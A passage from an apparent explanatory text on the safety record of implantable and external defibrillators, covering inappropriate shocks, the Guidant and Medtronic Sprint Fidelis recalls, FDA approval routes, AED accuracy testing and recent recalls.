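With modern settings, inappropriate shocks have become uncommon in conventional ICDs. In PainFree SST, a study of about 2,800 patients published in 2015, 1.5% of patients whose devices had leads in more than one chamber received an inappropriate shock within a year, as did 2.5% of those with single-chamber devices. The risk accumulates over time. In PRAETORIAN, a randomised trial published in 2020, 7.3% of patients with a conventional ICD had an inappropriate shock within four years.

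PRAETORIAN compared these patients with others whose ICD lay entirely under the skin, with no lead inside the heart. This design avoids some serious complications of leads, but the device reads a weaker signal from further away and can count the heart's recovery after a beat as another beat. Over four years, 9.7% of the patients with under-the-skin devices had inappropriate shocks, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups. A newer filter and better settings have helped. In UNTOUCHED, a 2021 study, 3.1% of patients with under-the-skin devices had an inappropriate shock in the first year.

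Each new lead position changes the detection problem and can bring back errors that older devices had reduced. Medtronic's Aurora system has a lead beneath the breastbone, outside the heart. In its main trial, 29 of 299 patients received inappropriate shocks over an average of less than eleven months, most often because the device counted signals from the upper chambers as beats of the lower ones. The FDA approved the system in October 2023 without asking an outside panel for a recommendation (FDA, 2023). The agency accepted an inappropriate shock rate of nearly 10%, well above that of current conventional ICDs, in a device that keeps hardware out of the heart and blood vessels.

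Machine learning entered heart monitoring in a less dangerous role. In 2021 the FDA cleared Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, a pair of neural networks that check alerts from a small implanted heart monitor. The monitor sends recordings to a remote server, where the networks discard probable false alarms before clinic staff see them. Medtronic reported that the networks removed 74% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept 99% of the true ones. Because the monitor cannot deliver a shock, an error wastes a nurse's time or delays a diagnosis.

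Using a learned model to make the shock decision is harder. An ICD has to run for years on a small battery and can't wait for a remote server, and a model that missed 1% of fibrillation cases would be unacceptable. Langer and colleagues' patent anticipated part of the solution with a two-stage detector, in which a simple circuit monitors the heart continuously and activates a second one only when the rhythm looks abnormal. A learned model could serve as the second stage and examine only the doubtful rhythms, while the rate counter could still trigger a shock when the heart was beating too fast to wait for the model's result.

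## Defibrillator failures after approval: Guidant in 2005 and Medtronic's leads in 2007

An ICD can fail even if its detection algorithm is sound. In Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, worn insulation could make the device short-circuit as it tried to deliver a shock. A crack in Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart, could cause unnecessary shocks.

### Guidant and the Prizm 2 DR

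An ICD charges itself to several hundred volts before it delivers a shock. In the Prizm 2 DR, the insulation around a wire in the connector block, where the lead plugs in, could deteriorate inside the body. Current could then arc across the gap, and according to HMP Global Learning Network, this damaged the device's circuits. Because the high voltage was present only when the device charged, a patient might have no warning of the fault until the device tried to stop an arrhythmia.

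A panel of outside experts commissioned by Guidant reconstructed what the company knew. The main dates below come from *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) and from criminal charges described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

| Date | Event |
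|---|---|
| **April 2002** | Guidant changes its manufacturing process to prevent arcing |
| **May 2002** | An engineer opens a formal investigation after two failures |
| **November 2002** | Guidant makes a second change |
| **April 2003** | Guidant closes the investigation, and one engineer keeps watch |
| **August 2003** | Guidant tells the FDA that the changes did not affect safety or effectiveness |
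| **November 2004** | Guidant reopens the investigation after 21 failures, then closes it again |
| **March 2005** | Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, dies when his device fails |
| **May 2005** | Guidant alerts doctors as *The New York Times* prepares an article |
| **June 2005** | Guidant recalls the device |

Guidant did not retrieve the devices it had built before the first change. About 4,000 of them were still in stock, and doctors kept implanting them without knowing of the fault. Guidant shipped about 1,300 of these from its own inventory.

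Part of the explanation is how Guidant measured reliability. It aimed for no more than 0.032% of devices to fail each month, or just under 2% over five years, and in June 2005 the Prizm 2's failure rate was below that. But that rate counted lethal and minor failures together. The company's risk chart put any life-threatening malfunction, however rare, in the top category, but its rules did not require the committees reviewing such cases to tell senior managers. The chief medical officer of the defibrillator business learned of the failures from a sales representative in a casual conversation at a conference in March 2004. The engineer monitoring the closed case decided not to reopen it because the factory had already fixed the fault, overlooking everyone who had an older unit.

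Guidant had also reported individual failures to the FDA, which was receiving about 180,000 device reports a year. Oukrop's doctors searched the FDA's database after his death and found similar short circuits, according to HealthDay. They were treating 47 other patients with the same model. Two of the doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, urged Guidant to warn other doctors, but the company refused. The FDA received reports of Oukrop's death and of another patient's near-death on the same day, 10 May (Meier 2005, *New Report of Problems at Guidant*). It began looking into Guidant's handling of the fault two weeks later, after the *Times* article.

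On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, Guidant recalled three models, about 29,000 devices in all (Meier, 2005, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*). The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. By December, doctors had reported arcing in 32 of about 26,000 early Prizm 2 devices, with two deaths. The other two models, the Contak Renewal and Renewal 2, had a similar fault, with 35 failures among about 16,000 devices and five deaths.

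Guidant had stopped shipping the faulty Renewals in August 2004 but let hospitals implant those they already had. In January 2005 a company committee considered withdrawing them. It noted that by the time the statistics were certain, doctors would have implanted most or all of the devices, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot".

### Whether to replace a suspect device

Guidant defended its silence by arguing that a warning would lead doctors to replace working devices, and that the surgery was more dangerous than the fault. In 2006 Paul Gould and Andrew Krahn published figures that partly supported this argument. Of 533 Canadian patients whose doctors had replaced ICDs because of safety warnings, 31 (5.8%) needed another operation for major complications, and two died after infections.

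At those rates, replacing the device in 1,000 patients would cause about 58 major complications and four deaths, though the death estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two deaths. Guidant projected that between one and 2.4 of every 1,000 early Prizm 2 devices still in patients would fail. Some failures would not be fatal, because the patient would never need a shock. The projection may have been too low, since a dead patient's device often goes unexamined, and laboratory tests provoked arcing in about six of every 1,000 returned units. Even so, leaving the device in place was probably safer for the average patient than replacing it.

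Some patients, such as Oukrop, were far from average. He was young and had an inherited heart disease, and his doctors said they would have replaced his device quickly had they known of the defect. The risks of replacement surgery were also no reason to implant the 4,000 units that were still unused. Withdrawing them would have cost Guidant money and might have caused shortages, but no patient would have needed a second operation.

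In 2010 Guidant pleaded guilty to two criminal misdemeanours over its reporting to the FDA. According to IndustryWeek, it admitted making a false statement about the Prizm 2 in a required submission and failing to notify the agency of a correction to the Renewal. Judge Donovan Frank rejected the first plea agreement, partly because it did not include probation. In January 2011 he imposed three years of probation and more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The financial penalty was about 1% of what Boston Scientific had paid for Guidant in 2006.

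### Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead

A lead bends with every heartbeat, about 100,000 times a day. The Sprint Fidelis was thinner than Medtronic's earlier leads and easier to thread through a vein as a result, and it soon became the company's best-selling defibrillator lead.

The FDA approved Medtronic's Fidelis lead in 2004 based on laboratory tests, without a trial in patients. The approval was a 180-day supplement to one from the mid-1990s. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) explains that clinical data are compulsory only for "panel-track" supplements, which undergo the most demanding review.

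Hauser, who had warned about Guidant, was among the first to notice the fractures. His group in Minneapolis saw several of the new leads fail early and again searched the FDA's database, where they found reports on 679 Fidelis leads. About a third mentioned inappropriate shocks. By March 2007 Medtronic knew that leads were breaking in an unusual place, near the tip, but the overall failure rate did not yet look higher than for other leads, as NEJM Clinician reported. The company suggested that the fractures were largely due to how doctors implanted the leads.

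On 15 October 2007 Medtronic stopped distributing the lead and, in a letter titled *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), told doctors to return unused stock. According to the FDA, doctors had by then implanted about 268,000 of the leads worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States. The agency made this a Class I recall as well, and later attributed the fault to the lead's design.

The difference that prompted the recall was small. After 30 months, 97.7% of Fidelis leads were still working, according to guidance that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2007) sent to its doctors. The cardiologist who blogs as Dr. Wes (2007) reported in *Medtronic to Pull Its Most Popular Defibrillator Lead* that the figure for Medtronic's thicker Quattro lead was 99.1%. At those rates, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have, on average, about five Fidelis failures and two Quattro failures,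 a difference that could easily be chance. Among 268,000 patients, it would mean about 3,750 extra failures by 30 months.

The Fidelis leads also failed at a higher rate as they aged. DiMarco's *Recalled ICD Leads* reports that 1.29% of the leads in Canadian hospitals had failed after an average of 21 months. A later survey, summarised in Relias Media's *Management of Recalled ICD Leads*, put the figure at 4.97% after about 40 months. The average monthly failure rate had doubled, so even a large trial that ended after a year would have underestimated the danger.

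### How a broken wire imitates fibrillation

One conductor in the lead carries the heart's faint electrical signals to the ICD, and another carries the shock to the heart. If the sensing conductor cracks, its broken ends can touch and separate as the heart moves. Each contact can produce a voltage spike, which the ICD counts as a heartbeat.

A device that declares fibrillation when 18 of the last 24 intervals are short will then do so while the heart is beating normally. The algorithm is applying its rule correctly to false input. The shock doesn't repair the wire, so the noise continues and the device may fire again. If the shock conductor breaks instead, the device may detect real fibrillation but be unable to treat it.

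Several signs can reveal a broken lead. Some of the false beats come less than 140 ms apart, or more than 428 beats a minute, a rate heart muscle can rarely reach even in fibrillation. The lead's electrical resistance may jump. The noise may also be missing from the signal recorded through the separate shock electrodes, a check that *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* describes.

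Medtronic used the first two clues in software called the Lead Integrity Alert, which doctors could load into many implanted ICDs without surgery. It checked for impossibly short intervals, abrupt changes in resistance, and repeated brief runs of very fast beats. If it found two of the three, it sounded an alarm so the patient would see a doctor, and it lengthened the detection count from 18 of 24 to 30 of 40. A burst of 25 false beats would trigger a shock under the shorter count but not the longer one. But a patient in real fibrillation would wait a few seconds longer for treatment.

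The software considerably reduced inappropriate shocks but did not eliminate them. In Charles Swerdlow's 2010 study of fractured leads, nearly half as many patients received an inappropriate shock with the alert as with the older method, which monitored resistance alone. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks in implantable cardioverter defibrillator* examined lead failures at one hospital, including leads from other makers. Three of 35 patients with some form of lead alert received inappropriate shocks, compared with 16 of 59 without one. Those shocked without an alert received an average of 11 shocks each, while those shocked despite an alert received only one each. The study was small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

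Alerts can also be false alarms. *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing* (Aboud and Clair, 2020) describes a 76-year-old man whose alarm went off although his lead was intact. The device had been counting the heart's recovery after each beat as another beat.

A hasty correction can also do harm. In June 2005 Guidant warned that a memory error could leave some of its other ICDs stuck in one function, and advised doctors to set a data-storage option to zero. Within weeks, the company found that this setting could trigger the error in some devices. The FDA had classified the original problem as Class II, but it classified the recall over the mistaken advice as Class I.

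### Removing a lead

Doctors can usually take an ICD out through a small cut in the chest, but scar tissue binds an older lead to the vein and heart wall, and pulling the lead out can tear them. Doctors can instead abandon the old lead and insert another beside it, but this crowds the vein and makes later removal harder. Medtronic and its medical advisers recommended leaving working Fidelis leads in place because they considered either operation riskier than a possible fracture, according to a company statement reprinted by DOTmed.

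The Canadian survey supported that advice. Surgeons had revised 469 leads, 310 of which had failed. Complications followed 14.5% of the operations, and two patients died. In 2009 Medtronic reported that fractured Fidelis leads might have contributed to 13 deaths, four of them during attempts to remove a lead. Fractures mostly caused pain and fear. Medical Xpress' *Recalled ICD leads fail in women, youths most often* (2011) reported that about half of the patients with a fractured lead in a study by Hauser and colleagues received inappropriate shocks, but that the researchers did not link the failures to deaths or serious injuries.

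### New devices under old approvals

The Fidelis had reached patients by an ordinary route. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices via original and supplement premarket* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted every FDA approval of pacemakers, ICDs and related devices from 1979 to 2012, and found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 per original. More than a third of the supplements changed a device's design. Of the 64 supplements that went through the 180-day route from 2010 to 2012, only 15 (23%) included new clinical data.

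The case for supplements is that they bring small improvements to patients quickly and cheaply, and that the law allows the FDA to demand only the "least burdensome" data it needs, as Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2014) noted. The trials that established the ICD's benefit took years. If every new battery or circuit required a similar trial, patients would receive outdated devices, and corrections to known faults would arrive late. The original trial also remains good evidence that a shock ends fibrillation, regardless of which lead delivers it.

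That reasoning works best when engineers know what could go wrong and can test for it on the bench. It is weaker for a thinner lead that must bend hundreds of millions of times inside a moving heart. Dubin and colleagues tried to measure the risk by following 373 high-risk devices of all kinds, which had 10,776 supplements in total. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This doesn't prove that the changes caused the recalls, because heavily used devices may have both more supplements and more recalls, and makers also file supplements to fix faults.

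Medtronic did run a clinical trial of a more recent thin lead, the OmniaSecure. *Sensing and detection performance of the novel, small-diameter OmniaSecure defibrillation lead* reports no fractures in 643 patients over an average of 18 months. The Canadian failure rate suggests that a trial of the Fidelis of that size would have had about eight failures within 21 months. Eight failures might not have proved the design inferior, but engineers could have examined the broken leads before a quarter of a million people had a Fidelis.

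### What *Riegel* meant for injured patients

The Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* in February 2008, four months after the Fidelis recall. The 1976 device law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Court treated premarket approval as a federal requirement, so a jury that found an approved design unsafe would in effect impose a different one. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the injured patient but not those the device has helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, doubted that Congress meant a law protecting patients to take away their right to sue.

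Thousands of Fidelis patients sued, and a federal court in Minnesota dismissed their consolidated claims in 2009. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in October 2010. Mondaq (2010) called its ruling the first published federal appellate opinion to analyse *Riegel* at length. The judges held that patients must fit their claims through a "narrow gap", a phrase quoted by the defence lawyer Bexis (2010). A patient must allege that the maker broke federal law, or *Riegel* bars the claim. Because only the government may enforce that law, the claim must also rest on a duty under state law, such as a duty to build the device to its approved specification.

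Patients needed confidential documents held by Medtronic and the FDA to show that the company had departed from the specification. Judge Michael Melloy, dissenting in part, objected that the court was demanding details patients could not get before their case went ahead. Many patients still received compensation, because Medtronic agreed that same week to pay $268 million to settle Fidelis lawsuits. Prosecutors quoted in MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010) said Guidant had also settled most of its patients' claims.

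*Riegel* is easiest to defend when the FDA has examined a device thoroughly. The Fidelis received the same protection from lawsuits even though the agency had approved it by supplement, without a trial in patients. Patients who received the lead bore the risk of an untested change and had little chance of winning in court if the lead failed.

### How regulators and doctors watch ICDs now

Manufacturers can now detect many faults before a patient is harmed. Most modern ICDs send data such as the lead's resistance and recordings of suspicious rhythms through a bedside transmitter or a phone. Monitoring these data finds electrical faults far better than waiting for doctors to report them, but the data go to the manufacturer and the clinic, and the FDA doesn't routinely see them.

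Registries let researchers compare devices from different makers. From 2005 Medicare required hospitals to submit data on many of the ICDs it paid for, but it dropped the requirement in 2018. The national registry built on those data mainly recorded the operation and the hospital stay, so researchers could not easily use it to detect a lead that broke three years later. The Department of Veterans Affairs follows its own patients for longer, and by 2010 its surveillance programme had reported on 4,659 Fidelis leads.

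The FDA has also required a unique identifier on the labels of high-risk devices since 2014. A hospital that stores the identifier can quickly find every patient with a recalled model. Insurance claims generally omit it, so researchers struggle to link later deaths to particular devices.

Good data on device failures do not always lead to a recall. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate of a widely used implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead*, a 2024 study by researchers independent of the manufacturer, found that Biotronik's Linox leads, which the company had not recalled, failed unusually often and that the failure rate increased as the leads aged.

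In August 2025 the FDA issued an early alert about Boston Scientific's Endotak Reliance leads, some of which dated back to 2002. Calcium can build up on the coated coils that deliver the shock, raising the lead's resistance until the shock may be too weak to work. Boston Scientific had reported 386 serious injuries and 16 deaths associated with the problem. Because the resistance rises slowly, doctors can often track it by remote monitoring and decide whether to replace the lead before the patient needs a shock.

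## The public defibrillator: an algorithm tested on recorded heart rhythms

An ICD stays in one patient for years, and a doctor can adjust its settings for that person. An AED uses the same settings for everyone and has to assess a new patient's heart rhythm within seconds, through pads that a bystander has just stuck to the chest. Makers test the algorithm before sale on a library of recorded heart rhythms that experts have already classified.

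### How an AED decides

According to Philips (2017), its AEDs measure the electrical resistance between the two pads. If the resistance is too high, a pad has probably come loose, so a recorded voice tells the rescuer to press the pads down.

The device also checks for artefact, which is any electrical signal that doesn't come from the heart. Chest compressions, gasping and a jolting ambulance can cause it. Movement also changes the resistance between the pads, so the device compares that resistance with the heart trace. If the two vary together and the interference is large, the device tells the rescuer to stop touching the patient.

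This check sometimes fails. In one case Philips describes, a rescuer was giving very rapid compressions to a patient whose heart had no electrical activity. The AED wrongly classified the compressions as a dangerous rhythm and advised a shock, but it kept monitoring and disarmed itself when the compressions stopped.

The algorithm divides the trace into segments of 4.5 seconds and measures four properties of each.

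| Property | What the device measures | What favours a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate** | Beats per minute | A fast rhythm |
| **Conduction** | The shape of the main deflection in each beat | Wide, smooth deflections, because the heart muscle is not contracting in unison |
| **Stability** | How closely successive beats resemble each other | Beats that keep changing shape |
| **Amplitude** | The height of the signal | At least 0.1 millivolts; below that, the device assumes the heart has no electrical activity |

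The heart rate needed for a shock depends on the other measurements. A chaotic rhythm can qualify at about 135 beats a minute, while a steady one with wide beats needs at least 165. A rhythm with narrow, normal beats never qualifies, so an infant whose healthy heart is racing at 250 beats a minute gets no shock.

The AED needs at least one shockable segment before it charges. If it finds two non-shockable segments first, it announces that it advises no shock.

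### The 1997 accuracy targets

In 1997 a task force of the American Heart Association (AHA) recommended how makers should test these algorithms and report the results. It said they should use one set of recordings to design the algorithm and a separate set to validate it. Engineers who adjust an algorithm until it handles one set may only have fitted it to the quirks of those recordings, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on the next patient.

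Philips collected more than 3,000 recordings and divided them randomly between the two sets. Three cardiologists reviewed each recording, and the majority view counted as the right answer. The cardiologists disagreed most often about ventricular tachycardia, because some patients with this rhythm still have a pulse and an AED should not shock them.

The table gives the AHA's targets and the results that Philips reports for adults.

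| Rhythm | Target | Minimum recordings | Lower confidence limit | Philips result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ventricular fibrillation with large waves** | Sensitivity over 90% | 200 | 87% | 99% of 300 |
| **Rapid ventricular tachycardia** | Sensitivity over 75% | 50 | 67% | 78% of 100 |
| **Normal rhythm** | Specificity over 99% | 100 | 97% | 100% of 300 |
| **No electrical activity** | Specificity over 95% | 100 | 92% | 100% of 100 |
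| **Other non-shockable rhythms** | Specificity over 95% | 35 | 88% | 100% of 450 |

The AHA set no target for fibrillation with very small waves or for slower ventricular tachycardia, and asked makers only to report how their devices handled them. Philips's algorithm advised a shock for 54% of the small-wave fibrillation recordings and 24% of the slower tachycardias that its cardiologists considered shockable. The 99% in the table doesn't cover all fibrillation. Philips defends the caution by saying that small waves can be artefact from someone handling the patient, and that a minute or two of chest compressions may make a heart in small-wave fibrillation more responsive to a shock.

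The lower confidence limits allow for luck in the choice of recordings. If a device gets a share *s* of *n* recordings right, an approximate limit is *s* − 1.28 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 180 correct answers out of 200, this gives 87%. A device with a true sensitivity below 87% would get a score that high less than about one time in ten. The limit is looser for rapid ventricular tachycardia, at 67%, because the minimum sample is only 50 recordings.

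For Philips's 78% sensitivity to rapid tachycardia, the formula gives a lower limit of about 73%. The algorithm met the 75% target on the recordings, but its true sensitivity could be slightly below that. It also made no errors on 850 non-shockable recordings, but at the same level of confidence, its true error rate on such rhythms could be as high as one in 370.

These calculations assume that the recordings are independent. Three FDA scientists, Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, warn in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (2010) that several recordings from one patient may resemble each other, which would affect the confidence limits. They also point out that the AHA's tests use recordings free of artefact. An algorithm can therefore meet every target without being shown to work while a rescuer leans on the patient. Cummins, Stults and colleagues tested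 three devices with an earlier library and cautioned, in *A new rhythm library for testing automatic external defibrillators*, that no library could replace field trials.

Another gap is that nobody has set separate targets for children, according to *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children. Its researchers therefore used the adult targets. Philips also used them, with only 73 recordings of fibrillation in children.

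The targets demand more specificity than sensitivity, even though a missed fibrillation can kill. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* justifies this on the grounds that a wrong shock could stop a beating heart. In a patient who has no pulse, however, a needless shock mainly interrupts chest compressions. The high specificity targets therefore partly protect people who have a pulse, to whom a bystander should never have attached an AED.

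### Why the rescuer must check the patient first

If a share *p* of the people an AED examines have a shockable rhythm, the proportion of its shocks that are right is:

*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose an AED has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and rescuers use it on 1,000 people who have collapsed.

| | 250 have a shockable rhythm | 10 have a shockable rhythm |
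|---|---|---|
| **Correct shocks** | 225 | 9 |
| **Missed shocks** | 25 | 1 |
| **Wrong shocks** | About 38 | About 50 |
| **Share of shocks that are right** | 86% | 15% |

Both columns use the same algorithm. The left-hand column resembles people in cardiac arrest, who are unresponsive and not breathing normally. The right-hand column could describe rescuers attaching the device to anyone who faints. Krauthamer and colleagues did a similar calculation with a specificity of 99%. They used a hospital study in which 23% of adults and 14% of children in apparent cardiac arrest had shockable rhythms. About 96% of shocks to adults and 94% of shocks to children would be correct.

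The 15% figure is pessimistic, because most people who faint have a normal rhythm, for which the target is 99%, and good devices do better than the targets. But makers measure that performance on recordings or on people in cardiac arrest, and it may not hold for someone who is awake and moving. The algorithm also can't feel for a pulse, so it can't always tell a fatal ventricular tachycardia from one the patient is surviving.

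The rescuer supplies this information by checking the patient. According to a recall record copied by RegDataLab, the LIFEPAK CR2 is for patients who are unconscious, not breathing normally and showing no signs of circulation. The FDA approves that instruction along with the device. Passing every test in the library supports using an AED on people who meet these conditions, but nobody has shown that the device can safely screen everyone else.

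### Accuracy in the field

AEDs store the rhythms they analyse, so researchers can later check the devices' decisions. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use in the out-of-hospital* (2001) checked decisions made during cardiac arrests between 1995 and 1997. A paramedic and a physician independently reviewed 3,448 rhythms, and a medical director settled their disagreements without knowing which reviewer had given which answer.

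Specificity was 99.9%, with only two wrong shocks. Sensitivity was 81.0%, well below the AHA's target for fibrillation, because 130 shockable rhythms went without a shock. The reviewers attributed 55 of the missed shocks to the device and 70 to the operator, and could not classify the other five. Excluding the operators' errors raises sensitivity to about 90%. Training operators to recognise when the device is analysing a rhythm, or adding an audible prompt, could prevent some of their errors.

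About a fifth of the rhythms in that review were shockable, so the group resembled the left-hand column of the worked example, and rescuers were mostly using AEDs on the right people.

A newer study, *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, found a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3%. Its AEDs began analysing the rhythm during chest compressions. Rescuers normally have to stop compressions for the analysis, which cuts off the little blood flow they provide. During compressions, the algorithm correctly ruled out a shock for only 86.5% of patients with no electrical activity in the heart, below the 95% target. Its overall results were better because it could check its initial result during a five-second pause.

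### Trials in public places and at home

However accurate its algorithm, an AED saves lives only if somebody brings it in time. The Public Access Defibrillation trial, published in 2004, tested whether giving AEDs to trained volunteers improved survival. Researchers at 24 centres in the United States and Canada recruited places such as shopping malls, hotels and apartment blocks, and randomly chose whether the volunteers there learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) or also how to use an AED. Thirty people survived to leave hospital where volunteers had AEDs, compared with 15 where volunteers were trained only in CPR. The volunteers delivered no inappropriate shocks.

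Almost all of the benefit was in public places, as only two of the survivors had collapsed in residential buildings. *Public-Access Defibrillation* (2004), a commentary for doctors, concluded that AEDs were most useful where someone was reasonably likely to see a collapse.

Most cardiac arrests happen at home, but putting AEDs there barely changed the death rate in the Home Automated External Defibrillator Trial, published in 2008. The trial enrolled 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack but did not qualify for an ICD, and gave half of them an AED for the home. Over about three years, 6.4% of those with an AED died, compared with 6.5% of those without one. People used the AEDs on only 32 patients, 14 of whom received a shock. Many patients collapsed away from home or with nobody watching, so the algorithm's accuracy could not help them.

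### The FDA's order of 2015

AEDs were officially Class III devices, but for decades makers had sold them through 510(k) clearance. The 1976 device law allowed this for some older types of device until the FDA issued an order requiring premarket approval. In 2009 the FDA received a petition to move AEDs down to Class II. In January 2011 an expert panel recommended premarket approval, partly because AEDs save lives and partly because of their record of faults.

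ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) reports that the FDA received about 72,000 adverse event reports on AEDs between January 2005 and September 2014. Healio's *FDA reevaluates safety of automated external defibrillators* (2015) counts 111 recalls since 2005, covering more than two million devices. The FDA issued its order requiring premarket approval in January 2015.

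The order had little to do with how AEDs recognise fibrillation. In the text published in the Federal Register (2015), the FDA traced the recalls most often to poor control of design and purchasing and inadequate checks on incoming parts. The largest problem of the period was a faulty electrical component in three Philips models that could stop them from delivering a shock. According to AAOMS, an association of oral surgeons, Philips began recalling about 700,000 of these devices in September 2012.

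More recent data show the same pattern. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists 79,457 AED reports from 2021 to mid-2026, some of them on hospital and ambulance defibrillators that can work as AEDs.

| Reported problem | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| **Failed self-test** | 13,619 |
| **Would not switch on** | 11,774 |
| **Could not obtain readings** | 9,493 |
| **Failed to deliver a shock** | 3,360 |
| **Battery problem** | 2,592 |
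| **Misinterpreted a signal** | 434 |

Misinterpreted signals appear in about 0.5% of the reports. The true share of decision errors is probably higher, because a wrongly withheld shock is discovered only if an expert examines the stored trace. Even so, the hardware evidently fails far more often than the algorithm.

The 510(k) process was poorly suited to catching faults of this kind. The FDA generally did not inspect a factory before clearing a device, and the law mostly prevented it from refusing clearance because of bad manufacturing. Makers needed a new clearance only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Many of the changes that led to recalls did not meet that threshold, so the FDA had not reviewed them. Under premarket approval, a maker must also describe its factory and manufacturing methods, and more changes require review.

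The evidence required for the algorithm hardly changed. The FDA expected many makers to rely on clinical data they already had or had submitted for clearance. In a webinar for manufacturers, FDA staff confirmed that inspectors would visit before approval and said new pads would generally need only bench and animal tests (FDA, 2015).

### Objections to the order

The FDA received 66 comments on its proposal. Many commenters argued that AEDs had already been shown to work, and that a costlier review would raise prices, slow innovation and reduce the number of devices installed. The agency replied that better quality would save money on recalls, and that most makers could readily obtain the data they needed. Makers could go on selling existing models if they declared within 90 days that they would apply for approval, and then applied within 18 months. Makers of batteries, pads and other essential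 accessories had five years.

Other commenters blamed AED owners for letting batteries expire and skipping routine checks. The FDA agreed that maintenance and training mattered but said its review had focused on design and manufacturing faults.

The most damaging objections concerned the agency's data. The agency did not know how many AEDs were in use, so it could not calculate a failure rate. One commenter found no significant increase in the rate of reports between 2007 and 2011. Others said that most reports came from self-tests that had found a fault before anyone needed the AED. They considered such a test a success because the owner could then repair the device.

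The FDA conceded that it lacked complete figures on the number of devices and said it had never meant to estimate failure rates. It argued that some self-test failures revealed serious defects that could leave a device unusable in an emergency. This is a fair point, since someone may collapse before a defective AED is replaced. But the agency never showed that AEDs were unreliable compared with other electronic devices, or that they were getting worse.

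It also could not show that premarket approval would fix the problem. One commenter argued that many recalls came from hidden faults in components bought from suppliers, which a stricter review of changes would not have caught. The FDA accepted that recalls might continue. The failures of Guidant's ICDs and Medtronic's leads, all sold under premarket approval, support the commenter. The strongest argument for the order is that it let the FDA inspect the factory before approval and review changes that makers had previously judged for themselves.

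One commenter objected to the FDA's use of the word "diagnose", arguing that an AED merely senses a rhythm. The agency replied that deciding whether a patient needs a shock is a diagnostic function. The regulation itself uses the words "analyzes" and "interprets" instead.

### Approvals and recalls since 2015

The feared shortage of approved models did not last. The FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* lists approved devices from all the main makers, beginning with HeartSine in January 2017. Philips's HeartStart Home and OnSite models did not win approval until June 2019, after the company agreed in November 2017 to a court order that barred it from making or distributing AEDs at two facilities until they complied with the law. The FDA postponed the deadline for accessories from 2020 to February 2022 because of the pandemic. The agency tells owners of unapproved AEDs to keep them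 ready for use until they have a replacement.

It is hard to say whether AEDs have become more reliable. The FDA received about 14,700 reports a year from 2021 to 2025, roughly twice the annual average in the decade before the order. More devices in use and more diligent reporting could explain the increase, and the agency still doesn't publish the number of devices, which is needed to calculate a rate. The same database lists 25 recalls between March 2021 and May 2026. Twenty-four were in Class II, the middle category of seriousness, and one was in Class III.

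These recalls again mostly concern hardware, manufacturing and servicing. In February 2025 ZOLL warned owners of 960 Powerheart G5 units that long exposure to extreme heat or humidity could make the devices fail their self-tests, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ZOLL Powerheart G5* (2025). In April 2026 Physio-Control recalled some LIFEPAK defibrillators because it had no proof that technicians had inspected the devices' performance after servicing, according to another FDA record.

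HeartSine, whose AEDs were the first approved under the order, has had the most extensive recent problems. In June 2025 its owner, Stryker, announced that a circuit-board manufacturing problem could make some units fail. *HeartSine AED Recall* (2025), a page by an equipment seller, cites an FDA figure of more than 190,000 units. A separate 2025 notice in HeartSine's *Field Safety Notices* warned that bent pins or a badly inserted battery-and-pad pack could prevent a shock.

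Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026) reported two more problems in July. An internal component could develop an intermittent fault, and some units had reached customers without instructions for a check owners should make every three months. Stryker found the faults during reworking and quality tests and knew of no harm to patients. According to Recall Atlas, Canada's health ministry listed a recall of the same models on 25 November 2026 as Type I, its most serious category.

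Stryker expects to supply the last replacements by 31 May 2027, almost two years after its first warning. Until then, it advises owners who have no other AED to keep the affected one in service. This is sensible if few units will fail, as the company's tests suggest, because an AED that might fail is much better than none. Replacing an AED does not require surgery, as replacing an ICD does, so the only obstacle is supply.

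### Neural networks and the same test

The 1997 targets apply to an algorithm's answers, regardless of how it produces them. Makers can therefore use the targets to test a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The patent *Automatic external defibrillator having a ventricular fibrillation detector* (Google Patents), granted in 2001, already describes an AED with a trained neural network.

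On clean recordings, such networks have little room to improve on older methods. *Multi-layer perceptron neural network-based algorithm for automatic external defibrillator* reports a sensitivity of 98.7% for fibrillation and 81.0% for ventricular tachycardia, close to Philips's 99% and 78%. The test used almost 1.5 million segments, but Krauthamer and colleagues' warning about related recordings implies that this number is less impressive if many segments came from the same patients. Keeping the design and validation sets separate also matters more for a network, because it can memorise its examples. The safest way is to put all of a patient's recordings in the same set.

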